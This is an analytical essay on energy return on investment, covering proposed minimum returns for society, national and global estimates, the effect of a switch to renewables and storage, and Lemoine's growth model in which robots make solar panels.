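Prices are a better guide to energy return when they stay close to costs. Before about 1970, the Texas Railroad Commission, a state regulator, limited oil production to keep prices stable and somewhat above producers' costs. Until the late 1970s, the price-based return on US oil was close to the return other researchers calculated from the industry's energy use.

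Even without price shocks, no single price corresponds to a given energy return. Suppose two sources both have a return of 10, so each uses 100 megajoules to deliver 1,000. The first uses mostly fuel and other inputs that take 33 megajoules per dollar, so its inputs cost $3. The second uses more equipment and services, which take 13.5 megajoules per dollar, so its inputs cost $7.40. King and colleagues expect wind and solar power to resemble the second source. An economy that switched to the second source would spend more on energy at the same physical return, and the formula would wrongly show a decline in the return. *Evolution of EROIs until 2050* shows that return and price can in theory rise together, although the data suggest that they usually move in opposite directions.

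The longest price record also raises doubts about the link with growth. In England, the price-based return on coal, the country's main fuel, generally declined from 1300 to about 1860 and began to recover only after 1870, so it was falling throughout the Industrial Revolution. Part of the decline reflects the growing weight of London in the price data, since taxes there made up nearly a third of the price of coal. Steam engines and ironworks also contributed, because an economy that uses more energy per pound of GDP has a lower return at the same energy price.

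### Countries with low returns

Few countries could grow if growth required an energy return of 11, or even 5. Gonçalves and Trotter, in *The Decline of Global Energy Return on Energy Invested (EROI)*, estimated the returns of 76 countries from 1995 to 2020, using the OECD's input-output tables and converting spending into energy. Most countries had a return between 1 and 3. The few above 5 generally had a lot of oil or good sites for hydroelectric dams, and a handful were below 1.

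These returns are so low because Gonçalves and Trotter count every input along the entire supply chain. By this measure, nearly every country would fail Hall, Balogh and Murphy's test for a present-day society. This shows that a threshold from one study can't be applied to returns from another, not that most of the world is close to collapse.

A country can sustain a return below 1 because it can trade. For example, a hypothetical country imports 150 units of gas and burns them in power stations to generate 60 units of electricity. If the gas counts as an input, the return is 60/150 = 0.4. The electricity runs factories that make medicines, and the country exports enough of them to pay for the gas and still has plenty left. The energy surplus behind this trade comes from gas fields abroad. The importing country is limited by how much gas its exports can buy, not by how many units of energy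 its own power stations return. Gonçalves and Trotter therefore attach no special importance to a national return of 1. The world as a whole cannot import energy, so its energy industry must deliver more than it uses.

Gonçalves and Trotter also published the study in 2025 as a preprint with the same title. They found that the global return fell by 1.6% a year, or by about a third over the 25 years. If the decline continued until 2050, the energy sector would have to produce nearly 24% more than in 2020 just to meet the same final demand, and production across all industries would have to rise by 2.6%. *Emergência Energética*, an earlier version with data up to 2018, put the increase in the energy sector's production at about 25%.

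They conclude that the decline could be a considerable drag on growth, but the drag looks small by their own numbers. An extra 2.6% of production spread over 30 years is less than 0.1% a year, while the world economy usually grows by a few per cent a year. The energy sector's expansion sounds more alarming only because the sector is a small part of the economy.

The trend is also uncertain. The global return rose between 2012 and 2020, which Gonçalves and Trotter think was probably due to cheaper and more widespread renewable energy. Oil prices could also explain much of the rise. A barrel of crude cost about $17 in 1995, $110 in 2012 and $40 in 2020, so a return based on spending would fall and then rise even if nothing had changed in the oil fields.

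Other national studies measure energy flows more directly. *Developing an Input-Output based method to estimate a national-level EROI* (Brand-Correa, Brockway and colleagues, 2017) combines energy statistics with input-output tables for the United Kingdom. According to Court and Fizaine's review, the British return on final energy rose from 12.7 in 1997 to 13.8 in 2000, then dropped to 5.6 in 2012. Despite this drop and the financial crisis, the British economy was larger in 2012 than in 2000.

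China is a stronger counterexample. Feng and colleagues estimated in 2018 that its return on final energy fell from 11 in 1987 to 5.3 in 2012. Its economy grew by more than 9% a year over that period. Another team found that Portugal's return at the useful stage stayed roughly constant at about 3 from 1960 to 2014, a period in which the country became much richer. Court and Fizaine infer from the final-energy figures that the minimum return for final energy must be below 5, but add that nobody can say how far below.

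### What a minimum depends on

A minimum energy return applies only to the stage at which it was measured. The return on the world's fossil fuels is about 30 at extraction, 8.5 at delivery and 3.5 at the useful stage. A minimum of 11 would therefore be met at extraction but not at the other two stages, even though the world economy is growing. Hall, Balogh and Murphy proposed their minimum of 12 to 14 for primary energy, so it should not be compared with the return at delivery.

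*Energy Mix Constraints Imposed by Minimum EROI for Societal Sustainability* mistakenly compares the return on electricity from each type of power plant, including any storage the plant needs, with minimums that other researchers derived for oil at the well or for whole societies. It also warns against confusing measures based on cost with true energy returns, but supports its range of minimums with a minimum of 11 that Fizaine and Court derived from spending. Its limits of 60% and 90% for wind and solar power therefore have no sound basis.

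The minimum return also depends on how efficiently devices convert energy. Suppose a society needs 30 units of useful energy for everything it considers essential. The table shows the lowest return that would meet this need at different levels of device efficiency and energy production.

| Energy produced | Efficiency of devices | Needed for essentials | Left for the energy sector | Minimum return |
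|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3% | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 40% | 75 | 25 | 4 |
| 100 | 50% | 60 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 150 | 33.3% | 90 | 60 | 2.5 |

Better engines and boilers lower the minimum from 10 to 2.5 in this example. Producing 50% more energy has the same effect, if the society can find the extra fuel or land. The minimum return therefore depends on how much energy is available and what people do with it, so it can't be a fixed property of modern life.

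Court found the first of these effects in the historical record. As power stations, engines and other devices improved, the minimum return fell from above 20 in 1900 to about 6 in the 1970s, and it has barely changed since. Court argues that actual returns kept falling, so they moved closer to the minimum, and suggests that this could partly explain why the world economy has grown more slowly over the last forty years.

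That explanation is hard to reconcile with Aramendia and colleagues' figures. Between 1971 and 2020, the falling return on fossil fuels reduced the delivered energy by only 1.4%, while devices became more than a third more efficient. These figures measure energy rather than exergy, so they don't directly contradict Court's, but they make a large effect on growth unlikely.

Correlations across countries have a different weakness, because rich countries tend to have more efficient equipment, better public services and more to sell abroad, all of which could raise both the measured energy return and the quality of life. When the return is calculated from spending on energy, the calculation itself produces part of the correlation. A country that gets rich from software or tourism spends a smaller share of its GDP on energy, so its calculated return rises even if its energy supply stays the same.

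Some critics object to applying energy return to whole societies. Engineers and ecologists developed the measure to compare physical processes, such as two ways of making fuel, where analysts can list the inputs and outputs. Others then extended it to entire societies and used it to speculate about how complex or prosperous a civilisation can be. The energy inputs to an oil field are fairly clear, but for a society analysts have to decide whether a nurse's salary, a school or a road is an input to getting energy or a benefit of having it, and that decision can produce almost any return.

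Defenders of the societal measure reply that the surplus still limits what a society can do. Norway and Cavalié concede that estimates of the minimum "remain speculative", but maintain that net energy is what supports growth, health care, education and new technology. Hall argues that energy return gives information that prices don't, because subsidies distort prices and prices reflect the present much more than the future. This is a good reason to measure energy directly and to distrust national returns that researchers have inferred from prices.

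The defenders are right about the surplus, but a limit on the surplus is not the same as a minimum return. Economists can derive a minimum within a particular model, as *Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine, 2025) does for economies that run on oil or solar panels. Outside such a model, the return at which growth stops depends heavily on how much people consume.

The 2018 account of the world economy can be used to calculate the minimum energy return for growth. For every 100 units of final energy, people consumed 22.3 units of net output, and 2.4 units went into expansion. If energy production and consumption stay at these levels while the return falls from 9.4, growth stops once the energy sector's extra needs take up the 2.4 units. That happens at a return of 7.7 if the sector needs more goods and replacement equipment, or at 6.2 if it needs more running energy.

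Both values resemble the minimums in the literature, but the economy could grow again if people consumed 11% less. If they consumed nothing, it could grow at any return above 2.0 in the first case and 1.01 in the second, though growth just above those values would be extremely slow.

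## What a shift to renewable energy does to the return

Replacing fossil fuels with renewable electricity has a temporary and a lasting effect on the surplus. Building the new system takes extra energy, so the surplus can fall for several years even if the system's lifetime return is good. Once the system is complete, its energy return determines how much of its output goes to its own upkeep. Studies that report a falling return often combine the two effects.

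### The return that would match fossil fuels

Because electric devices waste less energy, renewable electricity can match fossil fuels with a return of only about 4.6 at delivery. Aramendia and colleagues derived this figure by comparing what one unit of final energy yields when invested in each system.

Invested in fossil fuels, the unit brings 3.5 units of useful energy. Users could have consumed it instead and got about 0.62 units of useful energy from it, so the gain is 2.88. Invested in a renewable system with a return of R, it brings R units of electricity, and one of these must go back into the system to replace the unit spent. Electric devices turn about 80% of the rest into useful energy, so the gain is 0.80 × (R − 1). The two gains are equal when

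R = (3.5 − 0.62 + 0.80) / 0.80 = 4.6.

The efficiencies of 62% and 80% are not in the paper's main text, but they follow from its other results, including a payback time for renewables that is 23% shorter when measured in useful energy than in final energy.

The break-even return varies by use, from 2.4 for road transport to 4.7 for mechanical work and 14.3 for low-temperature heating. It is high for heating because an electric heater saves little energy compared with a gas boiler, and gas has the highest return of the fossil fuels. Heat pumps lower it because they move heat from outdoors, delivering several units of heat per unit of electricity. If they supplied nearly all heat up to 100°C, the overall break-even return would drop from 4.6 to 2.2.

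The figure of 4.6 is probably too low. With a return of 8.5 at delivery and an efficiency of 62%, fossil fuels should return 8.5 × 0.62 = 5.3 units of useful energy instead of 3.5. The gap probably arises because the average of 3.5 weights each fuel by the final energy it supplies. Oil supplies a large share of final energy but a much smaller share of useful energy, so its low return pulls the average down too far. The earlier efficiency of 41%, which is 3.5 divided by 8.5, would be too low for the same reason. With 5.3 in the formula, the break-even is 6.8.

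A renewable system does not have to reach either 4.6 or 6.8. Every row of the table has the same useful energy, about 55 units, with efficiencies of 62% for fossil fuels and 80% for electricity.

| Energy supply | Energy return | Final energy produced | Spent on supplying it | Left for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 8.5 | 100 | 11.8 | 88.2 |
| Electricity | 10 | 76.0 | 7.6 | 68.4 |
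| Electricity | 6.8 | 80.2 | 11.8 | 68.4 |
| Electricity | 4.6 | 87.4 | 19.0 | 68.4 |
| Electricity | 3 | 102.6 | 34.2 | 68.4 |

At a return of 6.8, the electricity system uses as much energy itself as the fossil fuel industry does now. At 4.6 it uses more, but the total it needs to produce is still lower than the fossil fuel industry's. Even at 3, it would need to produce only about 3% more than the fossil fuel industry.

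### Storage and wasted output

Aramendia and colleagues took their returns for solar and wind power from the 2022 review by Murphy and colleagues. The lowest return is about 8, and the lower of the two medians is 11.4. These figures leave out curtailment (switching plants off when they produce more than the grid can use) and the energy needed for storage.

To include both, the researchers used this formula:

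adjusted return = (1 − c − s + s × e) / (1/EROI + s × e/ESOI).

Here c is the share of output that operators curtail, s is the share they store, and e is the fraction of stored energy that comes back out. ESOI is the energy a storage system returns over its life for each unit of energy used to make it. For batteries, the researchers used an e of 83% and an ESOI of 11.

They took c and s from eight scenarios for the European Union, France, Britain and the United States. Storage ranges from 7 to 30% of solar and wind output, and curtailment from almost nothing to 14%. The hardest case is a US scenario with high electricity demand, in which operators curtail 14.2% and store 24.8%. If batteries do all the storing, a return of 11.4 becomes

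(0.610 + 0.206) / (0.088 + 0.019) = 7.7,

and a return of 8 becomes 5.7. The typical system therefore stays above both break-even values, while the worst one falls between them.

The result depends heavily on the batteries. With another team's ESOI estimate of only 1.1 to 2.3, the return would drop from 11.4 to between 3.0 and 4.6. The published returns may also be somewhat too high, because studies that trace a plant's supply chain more completely find 13 to 33% more energy use. But the break-even is too high as well, because the fossil fuel returns leave out the energy needed to make the industry's equipment.

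### Projections for the complete system

The MEDEAS model gives a less favourable result. Capellán-Pérez, de Castro and Miguel González used it in *Dynamic Energy Return on Energy Investment (EROI) and material requirements* to simulate a growing world economy that gets all its electricity from renewables by 2060. The return of the whole energy system falls from an estimated 12 in 2015 to about 3 by mid-century, then settles at about 5.

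The model starts from the materials that solar and wind plants need and calculates the energy required to supply them. It assigns storage, spare capacity and extra power lines to the system as a whole, because different renewable sources partly make up for one another's gaps. It also counts construction energy when it is used, so the low point of 3 includes the temporary effect of building quickly. The later value of 5 is closer to a lasting return, though a growing economy has to keep adding plants.

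Capellán-Pérez and colleagues conclude that a return of 5 is too low for a complex industrial society, but the proposed minimums they rely on have little support. A fall from 12 to 5 reduces the share of energy left for users from 92% to 80%. Switching completely from fuels to electricity would give users about 30% more useful energy from each unit, which would more than make up for that loss. If the return fell to 3, the gain would be slightly too small to make up for the loss. But the MEDEAS scenario changes how the world generates electricity and does not electrify every car and furnace, so users would get only part of this gain.

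Sahin, Solomon and colleagues (2024), in *Systemwide energy return on investment in a sustainable transition*, reached a much more optimistic result for the world's power system. The return stayed above 16 in all nine of their scenarios to 2050. In the scenarios that minimise cost, it rises at first as solar and wind replace fossil-fuelled plants. Once solar and wind supply more than half of all electricity, the system needs more and more storage, and the return declines. The decline steepens as their share approaches 80%.

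The values of 16 and 5 are not directly comparable. Sahin and colleagues cover only electricity, while MEDEAS covers all energy. They also express energy inputs at the quality of electricity, so a unit of fuel counts for less and the return is higher. In both studies, storage lowers the return of a system with a lot of solar and wind power, but their estimates of how much energy the equipment takes differ, and the MEDEAS inputs are older. According to Aramendia and colleagues, solar modules have become substantially more efficient and wind turbines now produce a larger share of their maximum output.

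In these scenarios, costs also fall as the return declines. In those that minimise cost, the cost of electricity falls from about €71 per megawatt-hour in 2015 to between €45 and €50 in 2050. Two scenarios from the International Energy Agency keep more nuclear and fossil-fuelled plants and end with a return above 19, but their electricity costs €59 to €70.

### Why fast construction lowers the surplus

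Suppose fossil fuels deliver 100 units of energy a year and the industry uses 12 of them, which leaves 88. People decide to replace the fossil fuels with solar and wind plants that last 25 years and have an energy payback time of 2.5 years, like the first solar panels described earlier. A plant that delivers one unit a year takes 2.5 units to build. For simplicity, the new system also has to deliver 100 units a year, and it needs no energy once it is running.

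If people replace a tenth of the old system each year, construction takes 25 units a year. In the first year the fossil fuel industry still needs its 12 units, because the new plants deliver nothing until the following year. That leaves 63 units, and the yearly return of the whole energy sector falls from 8.3 to 2.7. The old industry then shrinks and needs 1.2 fewer units each year, so by the tenth year 74 units remain.

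After that, construction stops and the surplus jumps to 100 units. It falls again when the first plants wear out and people have to replace them. Averaged over many years, upkeep takes 10 units and leaves 90, slightly more than before the change. The surplus is low in the first decade only because all the initial construction happens then.

The share of output that goes into construction is

payback time × share of the system built each year.

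In the table, both kinds of plant have a lifetime return of 10, but those with the shorter payback time last only 10 years.

| Time taken to replace the system | Left in the first year, 2.5-year payback | Left in the first year, 1-year payback |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 78 | 84 |
| 10 years | 63 | 78 |
| 5 years | 38 | 68 |

With a payback time of one year, people could replace the system in 10 years and have as much energy left as they would if they replaced it over 25 years with the plants that have a longer payback time. If plants last 25 years, the published returns that Aramendia and colleagues used imply payback times between 0.7 and 3.1 years.

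The real fall could be smaller, because an electric economy needs less final energy and therefore fewer power plants. But making the electric cars, heat pumps and chargers would also take energy.

Using the usual lifetime accounting, Sahin and colleagues calculated that the energy investment takes at most 7% of the electricity users receive. When they count the energy in the year it is spent, the share reaches up to 16% in some years, but the yearly return does not fall below 5.

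### How large the temporary fall might be

*Implications of net energy-return-on-investment for a low-carbon energy transition* (King and van den Bergh, 2018) applies the same reasoning to the world's energy supply. It separates the energy needed to run each source from the energy needed to build it, and counts the construction energy at the time new plants are built. Its main scenario, from the International Energy Agency and the International Renewable Energy Agency, has a better than 66% chance of limiting warming to 2°C. In that scenario, net energy per person falls by 24 to 31% between 2014 and 2050. Preventing this decline would require 2.2 to 3 times as much solar and wind power by 2050 as the scenario includes.

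Most of the fall has nothing to do with energy returns. In the scenario, gross energy production rises by only 4% while the population grows by about a third, so gross energy per person drops by 22%. The declining return accounts for the rest:

| | Optimistic returns | Pessimistic returns |
|---|---|---|
| Share of energy left in 2014 | 94.0% | 93.3% |
| Share of energy left in 2050 | 91.5% | 82.9% |
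| Fall caused by the lower share alone | 3% | 11% |
| Total fall in net energy per person | 24% | 31% |

King and van den Bergh's way of counting energy makes the fall look even larger. They count the 95 exajoules of coal that power stations burned in 2014 as energy supplied, but at their assumed efficiency of 37%, the stations produced only about 35 exajoules of electricity. Replacing that electricity with solar and wind power would therefore appear as a loss of 60 exajoules, even though users received the same amount of electricity. The required two- to threefold expansion is too high for the same reason.

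Slameršak, Kallis and O’Neill (2022), in *Energy requirements and carbon emissions for a low-carbon energy transition*, studied 14 pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C. They calculated the energy needs of 27 technologies and counted all the energy used to build a plant in its first year. Net energy per person falls in every pathway, by 10 to 34%. In the pathways with rapid emission cuts, it is 28 to 34% lower in 2030 than in 2015. In two pathways with slower cuts, it falls by about 10% between 2030 and 2040 and starts growing again after 2050.

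Here too, lower energy use explains most of the larger falls in net energy. The energy sector takes about 14% of final energy on average between 2020 and 2030. Even if it had taken nothing before, that would reduce the energy left by only 14%. If it had taken 11%, as in the 2018 account of the world economy, the reduction would be about 3%. Slameršak and colleagues say that net energy declines because the pathways assume more efficient energy use, and that this need not mean scarcity. In the long run, the return of the whole system rises in pathways that rely on renewables and falls in those that rely on bioenergy and carbon capture.

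Some of the inputs to both studies are out of date. King and van den Bergh's pessimistic case uses returns of 4 for solar power and 5 for wind, adjusted for storage with a 2013 method. Their fossil fuel returns come from a 2014 review. For fuels that users burn directly, such as coal with its return of 46, the return is measured at the mine or well, which makes the existing system look better than it would if measured at delivery. The optimistic case is closer to later estimates for renewables, and in that case the return hardly matters.

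Slameršak and colleagues estimated the construction energy of fossil-fuelled and biomass plants from costs in 2015 dollars, at 4.52 megajoules per dollar. Those costs are old, but construction is a small part of the energy such plants need. For solar and wind, they used published returns and assumed further improvement, an approach that has held up better. The bigger problem is that their pathways begin deep emission cuts in 2020, which did not happen. The fall in energy return they projected by 2030 is no longer a forecast for that year, although similar cuts could still cause a fall later.

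### What happens to economic growth

A transition to renewable energy could slow economic growth even if the final system has a good energy return. Sers and Victor (2018), in *The Energy-Emissions Trap*, built a model called EETRAP to examine this. The trap is that if the transition is too slow, society must either exceed its emissions limit or run short of energy. The model starts with roughly the world's 2016 energy system and calculates how much economic activity must go into the energy sector as renewables replace fossil fuels.

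In every run, the share invested in renewables by 2050 is much larger than the share that now goes into energy. If the return on solar and wind power declines as they supply more of the total, this investment crowds out other investment and growth slows. In *Against all odds?*, Sers adds that growth could reverse.

The model assumes that society moves from fuels with a high energy return to renewables with a lower one. That assumption looks weak now that researchers have measured the return of fossil fuels at delivery and found it to be about 8.5. A decline in the return on renewables is more plausible, since Sahin and colleagues also found one, but the decline they found is much too small to reverse growth. New power plants also need not crowd out other investment if people consume less during construction.

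Sers's later work is less pessimistic about growth. His *Towards an Ecological Macroeconomics* (2021) assumes that the return on fossil fuels falls with depletion and the return on renewables falls with storage needs. It finds that meeting the 1.5°C limit without removing carbon from the air takes immense early investment and fast electrification, and that a shrinking economy makes this easier. A subsequent paper by Sers finds that growing, constant and shrinking economies can all stay within the limit if investment starts immediately, but none can if investment continues as usual.

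A transition also changes debts, prices and profits, which energy accounts leave out. *Energy transition risk* (Jackson and Jackson, 2021) develops a model called TranSim to examine the claim that a falling energy return raises energy prices and slows growth. The model combines tables of trade between industries with a method that tracks every payment and debt. It therefore records spending on a new power plant as both a cost to the energy company and income for the firms that build the plant.

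Other models deal with depletion instead of a change of technology. Nakaya and Matsushima (2025), in *Oil Peak and the Decline of Net Energy*, project that oil production will peak around 2041 and its return will fall below 1 by 2081. They count the vehicles and roads that use the oil as part of the energy invested, so a return below 1 would not mean that oil fields use more energy than they deliver. Their formula also makes the return proportional to the oil left in the ground, so the return inevitably declines as oil is extracted.

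Carey King (2021), in *Interdependence of Growth, Structure, Size and Resource Consumption*, looked at who bears the cost when a resource becomes harder to extract. In his model, extracting one unit takes twice as much of the resource once half the stock is gone. Extraction and GDP eventually peak, after which profits fall to zero if workers can defend their wages; otherwise, profits survive and wages decline. King did not fit the model to a real economy, and its single resource regrows like a forest. The mechanism applies only loosely to solar power, because using sunlight does not reduce the supply, although the best sites may run out.

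## Growth when energy and robots produce more energy

Most models of energy and growth ask how much growth an energy supply allows. Lemoine, an economist at the University of Arizona, wanted to know whether energy could cause growth by itself. He started from the Solow model, a standard growth model in which people save a fixed share of output and turn it into equipment, and added energy as an input:

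output = A × labour^0.7 × capital^0.25 × energy^0.05.

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. In this type of formula, called Cobb-Douglas, each input can partly replace the others. A stands for technology, which Lemoine holds constant in most of the paper, so any lasting growth in output per person must come from energy. In his numerical examples, the population grows by 1% a year.

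### Four kinds of energy resource

Lemoine classifies energy resources by what people must do to get more energy from them.

| Resource | How people get more energy | Long-run output per person without technical progress |
|---|---|---|
| Harvested (wood, crops) | More labour and equipment on a fixed area of land | Falls |
| Mined (coal) | New mines, or more labour and equipment in existing ones | Constant |
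| Tapped (oil, gas) | New wells only | Constant or falling |
| Manufactured (solar panels) | New panels only | Constant, falling or rising |

When energy comes from biomass, a growing population has less land per person, so each additional worker harvests less energy. Suppose energy accounts for 40% of output and labour for 45%, and that land, labour and equipment contribute equally to the harvest. If the population grows by 1% a year, output per person falls by about 0.19% a year under Lemoine's formula. Technology would have to improve by 0.13% a year to prevent this decline.

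Coal removes this drag because a larger population can open more mines and send more miners into each one. Output then keeps up with the population, and even slow technical progress raises living standards. Lemoine calls this "energy-enabled growth". It requires either practically unlimited coal or discoveries that keep pace with the population.

An oil well is different because underground pressure determines how fast the oil flows, and adding workers doesn't speed it up. To get more oil, people have to drill, which takes energy. The outcome depends on how easily drillers can replace one input with another, measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, drillers can't do without energy, and wells that deliver too little of it can't support enough new drilling. In Lemoine's simulation of this case, output per person falls by 0.03% a year. If σ is above 1, energy can replace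 labour and equipment completely. When wells are very productive, plentiful energy then lets people use up deposits faster than they find new ones, and output per person falls by about 0.3% a year.

Solar panels, like oil wells, need almost nothing once they are running. But factories make panels, which don't depend on a deposit that runs out, so plentiful energy can go into making more of them indefinitely. Energy can drive growth without technical progress only in this case.

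The paper's title refers to a further argument, that societies may have had to use these resources in a particular order. Each new resource requires a one-off investment in knowledge and equipment. A biomass economy may be too poor to develop oil drilling or solar panels but rich enough to start mining coal, since some coal is visible at the surface. Coal can then make it rich enough for oil, and oil for solar power. Lemoine proves that this can happen if the investments are the right size, but he does not estimate their actual size. His December 2025 revision replaces the argument with a climate simulation that is still unfinished.

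### The threshold

Lemoine defines energy return differently from most energy researchers. He divides the energy invested plus the resulting increase in yearly output by the energy invested:

energy return = 1 + increase in yearly energy output / energy invested

= 1 + growth rate of energy / share of energy invested.

The energy invested is the energy used to open mines, drill wells or make panels. In the earlier example of the growing panel industry, making five panels took 50 units of energy and raised yearly output from 100 to 116 units. By this definition the return is 1 + 16/50 = 1.32, although each panel has a lifetime return of 10. If the industry only replaced worn-out panels, its return would be exactly 1.

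An economy can't invest more than all its energy, and it needs some for making other goods. The share invested is therefore below 1, so the return must exceed 1 plus the growth rate of energy. To keep energy per person constant, energy must grow as fast as the population, which gives Lemoine's threshold:

energy return > 1 + population growth rate.

With a population growing by 1% a year, the threshold is 1.01. An economy that can't exceed it would need all its energy just to expand its energy supply as fast as its population grows, so it can't stay on a steady path. This follows almost entirely from the definition. The 1.01 can't be compared with the return of 9.4 for the world's energy sector or the proposed minimums of 3 to 30, because those figures don't measure the yearly increase in output.

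### Why the return does not reveal the path

The return in the model depends on both how good the panels are and how people choose to make them. When panels improve, energy becomes more plentiful, so panel makers use more energy and less labour and equipment. Each additional unit of energy then adds less to output. The table shows how an initial return of 7.75 changes if panels become twice as productive.

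| Elasticity of substitution in panel making | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.75 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| 2 | 7.75 | 4.4 |

In the last row, better panels lower the return but leave society better off. A falling return therefore does not prove that an energy source is getting worse. The same is true of lifetime returns, because manufacturers have less reason to save electricity when it is cheaper.

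Lemoine's simulations also show that economies on very different paths can have similar returns. An oil economy in slow decline has a return above 1.01. In a solar economy with lasting growth, the return starts high and drops to about 1.05 because the economy invests so much of its energy in more panels. In another solar simulation, the return stays well above 1.01 but output per person levels off. He concludes that how far the return is from the threshold is a poor guide to whether energy is driving growth.

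The simulated levels deserve little weight. Lemoine sets the productivity of panels so that his return is 7.75, an average he takes from Slameršak and colleagues, but their figures are lifetime returns and he defines the return differently. In an economy growing by 1% a year, a return of 7.75 under his definition means investing only 0.15% of all energy (0.01/6.75). If 7.75 were the panels' lifetime return, replacing them would take about 13%. The error affects the simulations of the present solar economy but not his general results.

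### Panels made mostly with energy

Energy can drive growth in two ways, the simpler of which requires σ to be above 1 in panel making. As energy becomes plentiful, it replaces labour and equipment until panel makers use nothing else. Let a be the yearly energy output of the panels made with one unit of energy, and λ the share of panels that wears out each year. Then

growth rate of energy = a × share of energy invested − λ.

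The energy payback time is 1/a. How much people invest depends on their patience, which economists describe with a discount rate, ρ. On the best path for the people in the model,

growth rate of energy per person = a − ρ − λ.

Lemoine uses 1.52% for ρ and 0.5% for λ. In the simulation with lasting growth, σ is 2 and a comes to 5.4%, which means a payback time of about 18 years. Energy per person then grows by 5.4 − 2.0 = 3.4% a year. About 90% of all energy goes into making panels, yet output per person grows by only 0.23% a year, because most production still depends on labour. If a were 1.4%, which means a payback time of over 70 years, panel makers would keep using labour and equipment, and energy per person would level off.

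In the paper's notation, a is A_E × Q_S × κ^(σ/(σ−1)). A_E measures how productive energy is in making panels, Q_S is the yearly output of a panel, and κ is the weight of energy among the inputs. Lemoine's condition for growth is

A_E × Q_S > (λ + n) × [(λ + ρ) / (κ × (λ + n))]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where n is the population growth rate. With his numbers, this requires a payback time below 37 years. But his own growth formula is positive for any payback time below about 50 years, which is 1/(ρ + λ). The two disagree because his proof for the steady path checks that panel making doesn't need more energy than the economy has, but not that it uses positive amounts of labour and equipment. Adding this check moves the limit to 50 years. If panels lasted 25 years on average, instead of the 200 that his wear rate implies, the limit would be about 18 years.

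Real panels pay back their energy in a few years, but workers in factories full of machines also helped to make them, so the payback time alone doesn't show that they pass the test. Nobody can make a panel from energy alone, and Lemoine cites an estimate of about 0.42 for σ in resource mining. Panel making could be more flexible than mining, but this kind of growth needs energy to replace the factory as well as its workers.

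### Panels made by robots

The other way to growth is more plausible because it doesn't require making anything from energy alone. Robots use energy to make panels, and they also use energy to make more robots. If R is the number of panels and B the number of robots, the yearly changes are

change in R = A_E × (robots making panels)^κ_B × (energy for panels)^κ_E − λ × R

change in B = A_B × (robots making robots)^β_B × (energy for robots)^β_E − Ψ × B.

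Ψ is the share of robots that wears out each year, and A_B measures how productive robot making is. The exponents in each line add up to 1, so twice as many robots with twice as much energy make twice as many panels and robots. No worker or plot of land limits the process. Energy per person grows if

A_E × Q_S > [(ρ + λ) / κ_E] × {[κ_E × β_B / (κ_B × β_E)] × [(ρ + Ψ) / (β_B × A_B)]^(1/β_E)}^κ_B.

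The condition is much simpler if all four exponents are one half. The growth rate of energy per person, g, then solves

(g + ρ + λ) × (g + ρ + Ψ) = A_E × Q_S × A_B / 4.

Suppose panels last 25 years on average and robots last 10, so λ is 4% and Ψ is 10%. The discount rate is 2% and the population grows by 1% a year. Suppose also that A_B is 0.4, meaning one robot supplied with one unit of energy a year makes 0.4 robots a year. The table varies A_E × Q_S, the yearly energy output of the panels that the same robot could make in a year instead of robots.

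| Energy output of a robot-year's panels | Growth of energy per person | Growth of output per person | Share of energy invested | Lifetime return on energy used in panel making | Return as Lemoine defines it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 4% | 0.27% | 85% | 5 | 1.11 |
| 0.072 | 0 | 0 | 77% | 3 | 1.02 |
| 0.04 | −2% | −0.13% | 68% | 2 | 0.97 |

In the first row, (4% + 2% + 4%) × (4% + 2% + 10%) = 0.016, which equals 0.16 × 0.4/4. Including population growth, total energy grows by 5% a year. If people invested all of the energy, it would grow by 6% a year, the maximum for this system. In the last row, panels return twice the energy used to make them, but that leaves too little for the robots that make the panels, so energy per person declines.

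The break-even lifetime return of 3 is specific to this example. It leaves out the energy used to make the robots, and it would fall to 2.4 if panels lasted 10 years. The required payback time would also fall, from 8.3 years to 4.2, because the panels would have less time to produce energy.

### What the results depend on

Output grows so slowly in the table because Lemoine's robots make only panels and other robots. Workers still make everything else, so even in the long run output per person grows at just 0.05/0.75, or one-fifteenth, of the rate of energy per person. If robots also did the rest of the economy's work, output per person could grow as fast as energy, at 4% a year instead of 0.27%.

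The small gain in output also depends on the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which people can always find a use for more energy. In the first row of the table, energy use per unit of output would increase about fortyfold in a century. If each worker could use only a certain amount of energy, the extra energy would be worthless and output per person would stop growing. The growth of the robots and panels depends less on the formula. It would continue even if making them required robots and energy in fixed proportions, as long as the robots and panels could produce every input they use.

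Land is one input that energy and robots can't produce. Lemoine expects good sites for solar panels to remain plentiful for a long time, which is reasonable at present growth rates but less so at higher ones. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, argue that AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year and bring the limits of the Earth's energy supply from millennia away to within decades. By their reasoning, though, the time available is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so growing five times as fast would only shorten millennia to centuries. Still, a thousandfold increase would take about 234 years at 3% and only 49 at 15%. Once suitable land ran short, solar power would behave like biomass in the model, slowing growth instead of driving it.

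Minerals could cause the same trouble as oil deposits if mining and recycling didn't keep up with solar panel production. Lemoine acknowledges that panels need minerals but does not treat them as a limited input. He also leaves out the batteries and power lines that a solar economy needs. Including them would lengthen the payback time.

The model assumes that new panels and robots start work immediately. If they started work a year after the inputs to build them were used, growth in the first row of the table would fall from 4% to about 3.4%. A delay matters more when growth is faster, because the economy could have expanded further in the meantime.

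### Automation models without energy

Economists have used other models to show that robots can drive growth by making more robots, but they usually leave out the energy that robots use. In *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (Ray and Mookherjee, 2021), firms make robots with machines, robots and human labour. If robots can make more robots cheaply enough without people, and some households save enough, the economy can grow indefinitely without technical progress. Labour's share of income then approaches zero, although wages may still rise. Lemoine compares Ray and Mookherjee's condition on robot production to a minimum energy return. In an earlier version of their paper, this condition required a robot to make sufficiently more than one new robot.

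This growth would stop if the energy supply were fixed. Suppose all robots and all energy went into making robots, with the same robot numbers as in the example. New robots would only just replace worn-out ones once there were 16 robots for each unit of yearly energy, because (0.4/0.1)² = 16. With more robots than that, there would be too little energy to replace them all as they wore out.

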